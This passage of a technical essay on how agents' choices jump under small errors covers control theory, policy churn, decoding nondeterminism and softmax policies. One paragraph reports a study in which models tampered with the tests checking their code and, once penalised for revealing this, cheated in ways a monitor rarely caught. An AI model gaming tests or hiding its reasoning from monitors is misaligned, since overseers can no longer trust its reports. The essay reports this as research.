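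Demirci and colleagues then bound the loss from applying a policy designed for the wrong model to the true system. Under regularity conditions, the loss is at most proportional to the model error. If the agent also uses the wrong model to update its beliefs, the errors in belief add to the loss at every later step. These bounds require the value function to be Lipschitz, but the policy doesn't have to be continuous. This supports the deflationary argument, because an agent can jump between actions and still perform almost as well as possible.

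### Feedback and Doyle's example

Feedback can turn a small model error into a large loss even when the policy doesn't jump. Suppose a controller is meant to keep a machine near a target position, and according to its model, every step multiplies any deviation by 0.999. If the true factor is 1.001, the deviation doubles about every 700 steps instead of halving, and the loss grows without limit.

Control engineers once had reason to hope that optimal controllers were safe from this. In a linear-quadratic regulator, the state responds linearly to the control, and the cost is quadratic in both. If the controller can measure the whole state, the best control is a fixed linear function of that state, and the system stays stable even if the control acts much more strongly than the model predicts. The gain margin is how far this strength can differ from the prediction before the system becomes unstable.

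When measurements are noisy and partial, the controller instead uses a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by combining the model's predictions with the measurements. The controller and filter together are called a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows by counterexample that LQG regulators have no guaranteed stability margins.

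Doyle's system has two variables that both drift away from zero if left alone. The controller measures only one of them, with noise, and acts directly only on the other. Let m be the true strength of the control divided by the strength in the model, so that m = 1 if the model is right. The blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through the algebra and finds that the system can be stable only if

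k + f - 4 + 2(m - 1)kf > 0 and 1 + (1 - m)kf > 0,

where f is the strength of the feedback and k is the weight that the filter gives to new measurements. The inequality on the right requires m to be below 1 + 1/(kf). With k = f = 10,000, control that is one part in a million too strong makes the system unstable. The inequality on the left sets a lower limit on m, and both limits approach 1 as k and f grow.

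The product kf appears because the error travels around a loop. The filter estimates the unmeasured variable partly by predicting the effect of the control. If the control is stronger than the model assumes, the prediction is wrong. The controller then reacts to the wrong estimate, which makes the next prediction worse. High values of k and f amplify the error as it goes around the loop.

For any one system, small enough model errors still add little cost. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study a controller that treats its estimated model as exactly true. They prove that when the model error is small enough, the feedback rule changes at most in proportion to the error, and the extra cost grows only with the square of the error. They note that this is compatible with Doyle's result, because Doyle rules out a margin that holds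 for every system, while their threshold for "small enough" depends on the system. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (2020) describes a trade-off with robust controllers, which allow for model error in advance. Robust controllers guarantee stability, but their extra cost grows in proportion to the error.

Doyle's example shows that a policy can vary smoothly with the model and still be unsafe under small model errors. The simulation lemma doesn't rule out this failure, because it assumes bounded rewards and discounting, while Doyle's costs have no upper limit and continue forever. The example involves no near-tie and no switch, so it isn't evidence that jumps are dangerous.

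### What the agent's utility leaves out

An agent's regret measures only the losses its utility function counts, so a wrong choice can cause a large loss even when the agent's beliefs are almost right and its regret is negligible. When the robot's estimate is 0.91 and the true value is 0.89, its regret from crossing is 1, but the total loss is 31 if we include the owner's net. That total is more than 30 whenever the robot wrongly decides to cross, however close its estimate is to the truth.

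In general, let h(a) be the harm from action a that the agent's utility leaves out, so that the full utility is U(a) - h(a). If the agent takes â instead of a*, the best action by its own utility, the full loss is

[U(a*) - U(â)] + [h(â) - h(a*)].

The first bracket is the agent's regret, which is at most 2e. A near-tie in U places no limit on the second.

The 2e bound would hold if e included errors in the utility function. For the robot, e would then be 32, because it expects 1 from crossing and crossing is really worth -31. The bound would be 64, which is correct but of little use, and it would stay above 60 however well the robot knew the ice. The other guarantees have the same limitation. Kadane and Chuang allow errors in the loss function only if they vanish uniformly, and the missing 30 doesn't vanish as the robot learns about the ice. In the simulation lemma, an omission of 0.1 per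 step at γ = 0.99 allows a value error of 10 even if the transition probabilities are perfect.

A defender of the deflationary argument could reply that a wrong switch can also prevent harm. When p drifts from 0.91 to 0.89, the robot starts going round and spares the net. If the omitted harms are unrelated to the agent's utilities, a wrong switch is as likely to prevent harm as to cause it, so on average wrong switches don't change the amount of omitted harm. But the average matters less if the harm is irreversible, or if people rely on the agent because its usual action is harmless. An owner who has watched the robot go round every day for a month at p = 0.89 has no warning that a rise of 0.02 will make it destroy the net.

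Near a tie, a wrong switch usually loses the agent little by its own standard, so most of the safety concern about jumps comes from the value its utility function omits. The concern therefore depends on an error in the utility function as well as errors in belief. The utility error also does damage without any switch. At p = 0.99 the robot's margin is 9, far from a tie, and it crosses and destroys the net every time, for a full loss of 21.

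## Jumps measured in trained systems

A neural network has millions of parameters and no visible threshold like the lake robot's p = 0.9, so researchers have to count how often its choices switch. They have done this for game-playing agents during training and for language models that process the same input twice.

### Policy churn

Many game-playing agents estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. Training adjusts these estimates in small steps called updates. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues counted how often a single update changes the top-ranked action. They trained two agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games with three random seeds each. Using situations stored from earlier play, they compared each network's top-ranked action with that of a copy one update older. For deterministic policies, the average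 total variation distance between the two versions is the share of situations in which their actions differ.

"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" reports that a single learning update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, an effect it calls policy churn. More than 50 researchers had guessed how many updates it takes to change the action in 10% of all states. Their median guess was 1,000, but the measured number is about one. An agent like DoubleDQN performs about ten million updates, so its preferred action in each state changes about a million times on average.

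Many of these changes don't improve play. In Pong, the action still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when the score had stopped rising. Schaul and colleagues point out that very different policies can have the same value, for instance because no button has any effect while a character is falling. However, most switches were not between equivalent actions, and giving the agents extra redundant actions hardly affected how often they switched.

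To find the cause, the researchers trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then changed one thing at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the data or the targets the network was learning to predict. It fell sharply only when they froze enough of the network to make the rest linear. They attribute churn to the way each update to a deep network alters its estimates for all situations, and to noise in the updates, since DoubleDQN bases each one on only 32 examples. Small margins also contribute, since advantage learning, which widens margins by lowering the estimates of inferior actions, reduced churn substantially.

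Churn may be useful, because an agent must try different actions to find out which are good. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action 1% of the time, but in many games it learned well without any random actions after the first 2% of training. When the agent instead acted with an old copy of its network, replaced every 120,000 frames, its performance sometimes fell even with random actions. With neither random actions nor churn, its performance collapsed in most games. A copy replaced about every 1,000 updates gave most of the benefit, so far less churn would be enough.

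Churn can also feed on itself. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, study how an update for one situation and action changes the estimate for another pair. To a first approximation, the change is

α × k × δ,

where α is the step size, δ is the error that the update corrects, and k is the inner product of the two estimates' gradients with respect to the network's parameters. If the agent kept a table with a separate entry for each pair, k would be zero and the other estimates would stay put. In a deep network k is generally not zero, so estimates change in situations outside the training batch, and so does the top-ranked action. The targets for the next update depend on those estimates and actions, so the next update inherits the errors and adds its own.

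Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of situations at each update and penalizes changes in the network's outputs for those situations. In small arcade games and simulated robots, it reduced churn, improved learning, and helped wider and deeper networks learn better. They also describe a 2023 method by Kapturowski and colleagues that makes behaviour more robust by training an extra output to imitate the agent's greedy policy with some random actions mixed in. These results need not contradict the finding about exploration, since standard training produces much more churn than exploration requires.

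### Greedy decoding in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, so it has the same form as argmax choice. But a logit measures how likely a token is to come next, so two tokens with nearly equal logits may not be equally useful to the reader.

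Greedy decoding, which is deterministic in principle, can give different text on different runs because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) - 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ - 10²⁰) as 0.1. The size of the rounding errors depends on how many binary digits of the fraction the number format stores. BF16, which is commonly used, stores 7, FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23.

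Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups each, combining two types of graphics processor (GPU), two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The spread was largest for models that reason at length before answering. For one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviations across the set-ups on two mathematics tests were:

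| Format | AIME'24 accuracy (points) | AIME'24 length (tokens) | MATH500 accuracy (points) | MATH500 length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 | 1.04 | 2,774 |
| FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 | 1.12 | 2,090 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 139 |

AIME'24 has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. The text changed far more often than the accuracy. On MATH500, over 90% of the answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, which made "have" the more likely word.

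Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel computations. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this, because a GPU that repeats the same multiplication gets the same result each time. It attributes the changes to batch size, since a server groups requests from different users and standard routines add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the group. The company gave a 235-billion-parameter model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, these routines took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the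 standard ones.

Fixing the order removes the disturbance but not the jump. A slight change to the model's parameters could still reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. Higher precision makes the disturbance smaller, so fewer choices are close enough to flip.

A change in number format can alter a model's text without changing whether its answer is correct. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware and found that 49–100% of outputs differed, depending on the model and the task. With Qwen2.5-3B, only 26.2% of the answers to 164 programming problems were identical, but the programs agreed on whether they passed the tests in 97.6% of cases. Correctness changed more often in mathematics, where the same model solved 9 of 100 problems only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, although its total score moved by just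 one point, from 27 to 28. These counts fit the argument that wrong switches help about as often as they hurt, but whether a user got a right answer to one of those 19 problems still depended on the format. For a stronger model, Llama-3.2-3B, only 2% of the answers changed between right and wrong. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) reports the same pattern for diffusion language models, which generate text by a different process. Their overall accuracy hardly varied with number format or GPU type, but results on individual items did, by about 0.5–2.5% on questions and 3–10% on code.

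Agents that work through many steps have more opportunities to diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at 500 software tasks, with ten runs of each configuration. Success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the same configuration. Even with greedy decoding, one agent solved from 19.8% to 25.2% of the tasks. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then used different strategies. Rounding could cause this variation, but so could differences between runs in the agents' tools and their timing.

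### Changing the reward

The disturbances so far came from training noise or rounding, but Xu changed the reward on purpose, which is closer to what the discontinuity theorem describes. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model to score each kind. Model-1 and Model-2 had identical training data but slightly different reward models for safety. Model-3 had the same reward models as Model-1, but Xu removed from its training data about 200 prompts that human annotators found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large differences from Model-1 on safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training distribution.

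These results are consistent with the theory but test it only weakly. Xu gives no size for the change in the safety reward, and comparing a single pair of models isn't enough to distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous response. A stronger test would make the change in reward smaller and smaller and check whether the difference in behaviour stays large. Training is also random, as Xu acknowledges, so two runs with identical rewards can produce different models. Xu reports no repeat runs that would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Removing prompts tests the theorem less directly, because it changes the training data and not the reward models.

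Xu's other evidence comes from studies that other researchers designed for different purposes. They show that rewards shape behaviour, but none shows a large change in behaviour from a known small change in reward. In one, OpenAI models learned to tamper with the tests that checked their code. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the models passed more tests honestly, but a monitor almost never caught the cheating that remained. Xu interprets this as a jump between strategies, but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown. In another, Aggarwal and Welleck controlled the length of a model's reasoning by subtracting 0.0003 from its reward for each token above or below a target. An answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens therefore loses 0.3, which is a large penalty when a correct answer is worth 1. Xu describes a further study, in which researchers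 varied the mixture of training data, as only suggestive.

### Near-ties, large errors and amplification

A small disturbance can change behaviour because the options were nearly tied, because it caused a large error in the estimated values, or because a small early difference grew over many steps. One has to find the point where two runs first differ and compare the margin between the options there with the size of the error, because comparing finished models or texts can't separate these causes.

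Du and colleagues ran a small model, TinyLlama, on 100 mathematics problems in both BF16 and FP16, and the two formats gave different texts for 59 of them. In 30 of those 59 cases, the top two logits in BF16 were exactly tied where the texts first differed, so the median margin between them was zero. At comparable points in the other 41 problems, the median margin was 5.9. The rounding error inside the network was no larger in the cases that diverged, so near-ties explain why they did. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, reach a similar conclusion from four other models. Rounding changed the token probabilities by similar amounts in all four, so if one model's answers vary more than another's, the likely reasons are longer answers and closer choices between tokens.

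Du and colleagues tried to repair near-ties by rounding the logits into bins 0.001 wide and, when two tokens shared a bin, always taking the one listed first in the vocabulary. This had no effect. The change of format typically shifts the difference between two logits by about 0.037, far more than the width of a bin. Wider bins would absorb more of these shifts, but a logit near the edge of a bin could still fall on either side, so the jump would move to the edges of the bins rather than disappear. Recomputing the last layer in FP32 whenever the margin was below 0.001 worked better, raising the share of identical texts from 41% to 63%.

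In the other 29 cases the margin was above 0.001, and Du and colleagues attribute these to errors that had built up earlier in the computation. Many may still be near-ties, with margins smaller than the likely error. The average margin over all 59 cases was 0.039, so the 29 that were not exact ties averaged about 0.08, roughly twice the typical shift. Large errors are a clearer explanation when every layer uses an 8-bit format. Du and colleagues estimate that the error in the network's internal state is then about a hundred times the difference between BF16 and FP16. The same repair raised agreement by only 1 point instead of 22.

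Policy churn seems to come from small margins combined with large errors, since both wider margins and a linear network reduce it. Drift over a sequence of actions can't explain the 9% figure, because Schaul and colleagues compared the two policies on the same stored situations.

Once two language-model runs choose different tokens, they are continuing different texts, so their later differences no longer measure rounding error. Fu and colleagues therefore compared probabilities only up to the first differing token. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly altered the numbers that represent a prompt inside a model and found that the resulting runs moved apart in sudden jumps.

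Small differences can also lead to widely different behaviour when every step is continuous. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed models the probability-weighted average of all token representations instead of one chosen token, which makes each step a smooth function of the one before. Under some settings the text settled into a repeating loop, and under others it was chaotic, so that tiny differences grew exponentially. In the smallest model, changing only how the computer grouped requests altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic runs but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. The system is artificial, since the model sees only a fixed prompt and a single averaged token, and Jones distinguishes it from ordinary text generation.

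## Softmax policies

An agent that randomizes can avoid the jumps of deterministic rules by moving probability gradually from one option to another as its estimates change. The most common rule of this kind is the softmax policy, which takes action a with probability

π(a) = exp(U(a)/T) / Σ exp(U(b)/T).

Here U(a) is the expected utility of action a, T is a positive number called the temperature, and the sum runs over all available actions b. *Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) traces the rule to Luce's 1959 model of choice and, before that, to the Boltzmann distribution in physics. Game theorists use the rule in quantal response equilibrium to model players who make mistakes.

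With two actions, the choice probabilities depend only on the difference D between the actions' expected utilities. The policy picks the better action with probability 1/(1 + exp(-D/T)), which is 0.5 at a tie, 0.73 when D equals T and 0.99 when D is 4.6 times T.

### A bonus for randomness

The formula is the solution to a maximization problem. The entropy of a policy, H(π) = -Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how random it is. It is 0 if one action is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n actions are equally likely. Suppose an agent chooses π to maximize

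Σ π(a)U(a) + T × H(π),

where the probabilities must add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, setting the derivative for each action to zero gives U(a) - T(log π(a) + 1) - λ = 0. Solving for π(a) shows that it is proportional to exp(U(a)/T). Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs*, start from an agent with limited capacity to process information. It maximizes expected utility but can't reduce its entropy below some minimum, and the temperature is the multiplier on that limit.

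The entropy bonus makes the policy continuous because it ensures that exactly one policy is best. If two different policies were both best, a mixture of them would be better still, because it has more entropy than the two have on average. When the best policy is unique, the maximum theorem guarantees that it changes continuously.

A Lipschitz bound needs a little more. Write the objective as expected utility minus a penalty on the policy, and suppose the penalty is strongly convex with modulus μ. The best policy then beats any other policy by at least μ/2 times the squared distance between them. Let π be the best policy for utilities U, and π′ the best for utilities U′. Under U, π beats π′ by at least that amount, and under U′, π′ beats π by at least the same amount. When we add the two inequalities, the penalties cancel and leave

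Σ (U(a) - U′(a)) × (π(a) - π′(a)) ≥ μ × (distance between π and π′)².

The left side is at most the size of the change in utilities times the distance between the policies, so dividing by that distance shows that the policy moves by at most 1/μ times the change in utilities. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) uses this argument. *A continuous-time approach to online optimization* (2014) shows the converse, that the choice is Lipschitz with constant 1/μ only if the penalty is strongly convex with modulus μ. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) connects penalties of this kind with worst-case choice.

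For the entropy bonus, μ equals T if we measure policies by the sum of the absolute differences in probability and utilities by their largest change. Total variation distance is half that sum. So if no expected utility changes by more than e, a softmax policy moves by at most

e/(2T)

in total variation distance.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves a companion result for the case where changes in utilities and probabilities are measured in the same norm. The Lipschitz constant is 1/2 at temperature 1, and 1/(2T) at temperature T. This holds for every ℓp norm, including the sum of absolute differences, the straight-line distance and the largest difference. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1, and one had reported 1/4.

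*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a short proof for straight-line distance. If the utilities change in the direction of a unit vector v, the probabilities change at a rate that is at most the largest possible variance of an entry of v drawn at random according to π. A quantity between a and b has variance at most (b - a)²/4, and two entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2, so the variance is at most 1/2.

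The constant can't be smaller, because the response gets arbitrarily close to 1/2 when two options tie and all others are far behind. Nair confirms this numerically with two options worth 0 and eight worth -20, where the ratio is 0.49999995. A softmax policy is therefore most sensitive near the ties where argmax jumps. Away from ties, argmax is more stable, because a margin between the best option and the rest makes its choice locally constant, while softmax is Lipschitz everywhere but never quite constant. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) lists softmax and argmax with a margin as standard ways to get a Lipschitz policy.

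### The lake at two temperatures

For the lake robot, crossing is worth 100p - 90 and the detour 0, so it crosses with these probabilities:

| Probability that the ice holds | Argmax | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | less than 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.018 |
| 0.89 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.475 |
| 0.90 | either | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.91 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.525 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.73 |

An error of 0.01 in p changes the value of crossing by 1. Only one of the two estimates can be wrong, so the probability of crossing changes by at most 1/(4T) at temperature T, which is half the general bound. This limit is 0.25 at temperature 1 and 0.025 at temperature 10.

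The higher temperature makes the robot steadier but more reckless. When the ice is as likely to break as to hold, the robot at T = 10 crosses 1.8% of the time, so it would fall through on about one trip in 110. When the ice is certain to hold, it still takes the unnecessary detour 27% of the time.

The expected loss to the fishing net's owner is 30 times the probability of crossing. This loss is now continuous in p, but at T = 1 it is still almost 30 when the robot is sure the ice will hold.

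A softmax policy varies smoothly with expected utilities, but expected utilities can still change sharply when beliefs change slightly. If utilities span a range R, an error of d in total variation distance moves the policy by at most R × d/(2T), where T is the temperature. If the range is unlimited, this gives no finite bound. For the agent that guesses an unknown number and loses the square of its error, the softmax policy is a bell curve around the mean of its belief, with variance T/2. When a tiny probability of a huge number shifts the mean, the whole curve shifts with it. Behaviour can also change abruptly when a robot decides whether to cross ice that holds at 10 centimetres and breaks at 9.999. At T = 10, its probability of crossing falls from 0.73 to about 0.0001 when its belief about the thickness moves by a thousandth of a centimetre.

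The robot also still has to do one thing or the other each morning. Gavin and Jan discuss this difficulty in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They describe how people who always work on the top-ranked cause "flicker" between two nearly equal causes as new information arrives, sometimes losing years to the switches, and they propose that the effective altruism community use softmax to divide its people among causes. Unlike the robot, a community can put 52% of its people on one cause and 48% on another, so a small change in the estimates moves only a few people.

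A single agent can't split itself between two actions. A reader asked whether softmax avoids flickering at all, and Gavin and Jan concede that their answer is vague. If the lake robot samples a new action every morning, it flickers more than argmax does. At p = 0.9, its action differs from the previous day's half the time, even if its beliefs never change. The robot could instead draw one random number between 0 and 1, keep it, and cross whenever its probability of crossing exceeds that number. Its behaviour would then be steady, but its rule would again be deterministic, with a jump at a randomly placed threshold.

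### Long tasks

For agents that act repeatedly, Xu adds the entropy bonus at every step, so that the agent maximizes the discounted sum of its rewards plus α times the entropy of its policy in each state it visits. The temperature is α. In the Bellman equation, the maximum over next actions becomes α log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α), which is a smooth approximation to the maximum. An error of at most e in each reward still changes the action values by at most e/(1 - γ), as it does without the bonus. The softmax step then converts this into a change in policy of at most

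e/(2α(1 - γ))

in total variation distance, in every state.

This guarantee can be very weak. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 500, so the bound permits any change once the reward error reaches 0.002.

Small reward errors can also produce the large changes in choice probabilities that the bound allows. Suppose an agent chooses between two jobs and stays in the one it picks. The first job pays 0.002 less per step, which adds up to 0.2 over the agent's horizon, so the agent takes it with probability 0.12. If we raise the first job's reward by 0.002 per step and lower the second's by the same amount, that probability rises to 0.88.

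A higher temperature α would make the policy less sensitive to reward errors, but it would also increase the bonus for acting randomly. To ensure that reward errors of 0.01 move the policy by at most 0.1, α would have to be at least 5. An agent with ten actions could then earn a bonus of 11.5 per step by choosing uniformly at random, which is far more than it could earn in rewards per step if no reward exceeds 1.

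Xu varies only the rewards. Errors in transition probabilities have a larger effect, for the same reason as in the simulation lemma. If the next-state probabilities are off by d in total variation distance and the values of states span a range W, the same reasoning shows that action values change by at most γdW/(1 - γ). With W = 100 and the other numbers as before, an error of 0.00002 in the probabilities is enough to make the bound uninformative.

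### The price of smoothness

Randomizing lowers expected utility. The entropy bonus for n actions is at most T log n, so a softmax agent loses at most that much compared with always taking the best action. Setting T to δ/log n therefore guarantees a loss of at most δ. This temperature falls as the number of actions grows, which makes the policy change more abruptly.

Epasto and colleagues ask whether another rule could do better than softmax. They call a rule δ-approximate if its average choice is worth at most δ less than the best option. They first measure the distance between policies by Rényi divergence, a family of measures based on ratios of probabilities. The strictest measure in the family is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any action's probability rises from one policy to the other. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is large by this measure but adds little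 to the total variation distance.

With the temperature set to δ/log n, softmax has a Lipschitz constant below 2 log(n)/δ. Epasto and colleagues prove that no δ-approximate rule can have a constant below (log(n) - 2)/(4δ), so softmax is within a constant factor of the best possible. For a million options and δ = 1, softmax's constant is below about 27.6, and no δ-approximate rule can have a constant below about 3.

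Their proof of the lower bound is short:

1. Start with n equally good options. We can assume that the rule treats them alike, because averaging it over all relabellings of the options makes it no less accurate and no less smooth. Each option then has probability 1/n.

2. Make one option better by 2δ. If the rule takes it with probability q, the average loss is 2δ(1 - q). This may not exceed δ, so q must be at least 1/2.

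3. The probability of that option has risen from 1/n to at least 1/2, which is a divergence of at least (1/2)log n - 1. The utilities have changed by only 2δ, and dividing one by the other gives the bound.

An average loss of δ still allows an occasional terrible choice, such as walking onto ice that is as likely to break as to hold. Epasto and colleagues prove that no rule that is Lipschitz in Rényi divergence can guarantee never taking an option more than δ below the best. Suppose one option is 2δ better than all the others. A rule with this guarantee must take it with probability 1. If a different option becomes 2δ better than the rest instead, its probability rises from 0 to 1, an infinite factor, although the utilities changed by a finite amount. A rule that is smooth in this sense therefore can't give an option probability 0 for being bad.

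The guarantee becomes possible under a weaker distance, such as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Epasto and colleagues construct a rule called PLSoftMax (for "piecewise linear") that gives zero probability to options whose utility is more than δ below the best. The other options' probabilities are linear functions of the utilities as long as the ranking of the options stays the same. With two options, the better one's probability rises linearly from 0.5 when they are tied to 1 when its utility is δ higher.

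At the lake with δ = 10, the piecewise linear robot's probability of crossing would rise steadily from 0 at p = 0.8 to 1 at p = 1, so an error of 0.01 in p would change it by at most 0.05. Softmax at temperature 5 has the same limit, but at p = 0.5 it crosses about once in 3,000 trips, whereas the piecewise linear robot never does. The piecewise linear robot never takes an option that it estimates to be more than δ below the best, but if each estimate can be off by e, an option it takes may really be as much as δ + 2e below the best.

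If we measure the error in utilities by adding up the errors over all options, the Lipschitz constant of PLSoftMax is at most 4/δ for any number of options n, while that of softmax grows with log n. But a faulty world model can distort every estimate at once. If we instead let each estimate be off by up to e, the constant for PLSoftMax also grows with log n, and Epasto and colleagues prove that the same is true for every δ-approximate rule.

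Sparsemax, a related rule, replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities. It too gives poor options a probability of exactly zero. With two options it is identical to PLSoftMax at δ = 1, but with many options it is much more sensitive to errors. Epasto and colleagues show that when every utility can be off by e, the change in a generalized version of sparsemax can grow in proportion to the number of options. If a thousand options are tied, sparsemax gives each a probability of 0.001. If half of the estimates then rise by 0.001 and the other half fall by 0.001, it gives each option in the first half a probability of 0.002 and each option in the second half zero.

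### The unit of utility

Argmax choices don't depend on the arbitrary zero or unit of the utility scale. Softmax choices do depend on the unit, because doubling every utility has the same effect as halving the temperature. A temperature of 1 therefore means nothing until someone fixes the unit. This looks like a serious objection to softmax, because an agent's preferences alone don't determine how random its choices should be.

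However, every continuous rule depends on the unit of utility unless it ignores utilities altogether. Suppose a rule gives the same policy whenever we multiply all the utilities by the same positive number. Then we can shrink the utilities toward zero without changing the policy. If the rule is continuous, it must give that same policy when all the utilities are zero. This is true whatever utilities we started with, so the rule always gives the same policy.

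One could scale the temperature to the problem, for instance by setting it to a tenth of the range of available utilities. This removes the dependence on the unit of utility, but makes the choice probabilities discontinuous where all options have equal utility. Relatedly, Epasto and colleagues note that a rule cannot guarantee a loss of at most a fixed amount δ if its choices don't depend on the unit, or a loss of at most a fixed percentage if they don't depend on the zero point.

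### Duplicates and large numbers

Softmax also depends on how the possibilities are divided into options. In an example from Gerard Debreu, which Evans and Prokopenko retell, a traveller is indifferent between a car and a blue bus and takes each half the time. If the city adds a red bus that differs from the blue one only in colour, softmax gives all three options equal probability, so the car's share drops from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the traveller doesn't care about the colour of buses.

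n copies of an option have the same combined probability as a single option whose utility is higher by T log n. At p = 0.89 and temperature 1, the lake robot crosses the ice with probability 0.27 if its list contains one path across and one detour. If the list contains ten slightly different paths across and one detour, the probability is 0.79, even though the robot's beliefs and utilities are the same.

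*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) studies this effect in AI models that pick one option from a list, for instance to route a request to the right tool. In one test, a bank customer asked about the interest rate and annual fee of a credit card. The model gave the correct option a probability of 0.91 and an option about finding cash machines 0.03. After the researchers added five paraphrases of the cash-machine option, the correct option's probability fell to 0.17. Softmax explains only a small part of this drop, since five exact copies with unchanged scores would have lowered the probability to 0.79. The rest occurs because this model reads all the options together, so adding options also changes the scores.

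The usual fix is to weight the options by a base distribution b, so that π(a) is proportional to b(a) × exp(U(a)/T). Following Ortega and Braun, Evans and Prokopenko derive this form by replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty of T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from b, which is the average logarithm of π(a)/b(a). *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) presents the entropy and divergence versions side by side. If the base distribution assigns 1/2 to the car and 1/4 to each bus, the traveller again takes the car half the time. The weights only add T log b(a) to each utility, so the Lipschitz bound of e/(2T) still holds.

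Ahmmed and Tuhin instead divide each option's weight by its number of copies. They prove that this restores the original probabilities for exact copies if the division comes after temperature scaling. For paraphrases, they estimate the number of copies from how similar the options' internal representations are. With five paraphrases added, this raised accuracy from 57% to 74% in a model that scores each option separately. In the model from the bank example, it corrected none of the 32 cases in which the paraphrases had pushed a wrong option's score above the right one's. The method also brings back a small jump, because by default it counts two options as overlapping only if their similarity is at least 0.5, and each loses a fifth of its weight at that threshold.

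Options can also outweigh a much better one without being duplicates. Suppose one action is 10 units better than each of a million others. At temperature 1, softmax takes it with probability

exp(10)/(exp(10) + 1,000,000) = 2.2%.

If one of a million options is 10 units better than all the others, a softmax policy at temperature 1 chooses it only 2.2% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability to 99.8% but doubles the Lipschitz constant. This tradeoff gets worse as the number of options n grows, which is why log n appears in the theorems of Epasto and colleagues. No way of counting copies removes the log n if the million options really are different. A base distribution can help if it puts little weight on most of them, but the policy's choices then depend heavily on where that distribution comes from.

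### When the bonus misleads

In a long task, the entropy bonus affects the agent's current choice and also makes future states more attractive if the agent can act randomly there. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can collect this bonus from actions that all lead to the same next state. They propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead.

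The entropy bonus can also draw an agent away from tasks that need precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates this with a small example. An agent picks a number between -1 and 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state and all others to a bad one, and the agent then picks again. In the good state, numbers between -0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1 and all others give -20. In the bad state, every number gives -1. The agent should go to the good state and then pick a number between -0.1 and 0.1.

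With a temperature of 1, the entropy bonus makes the bad state worth more than the good one. (These calculations leave out the discount factor, which is 0.99.) In the bad state the agent can spread its choice over an interval of length 2, for an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, so the state is worth -1 + 0.69 = -0.31. In the good state it has to stay within an interval of length 0.2. The entropy of a continuous choice can be negative, and here it is log 0.2, or -1.61, so the state is worth 1 - 1.61 = -0.61. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus, learned to go to the bad state, while Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), chosen to represent methods without one, learned to go to the good state.

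Zhang and colleagues prove that there is no general limit on how much the entropy bonus can lower performance. For any decision problem with continuous actions, they show how to add states that leave the best policy's value unchanged but make the policy that is optimal with the bonus do as badly as the worst policy in the original problem.

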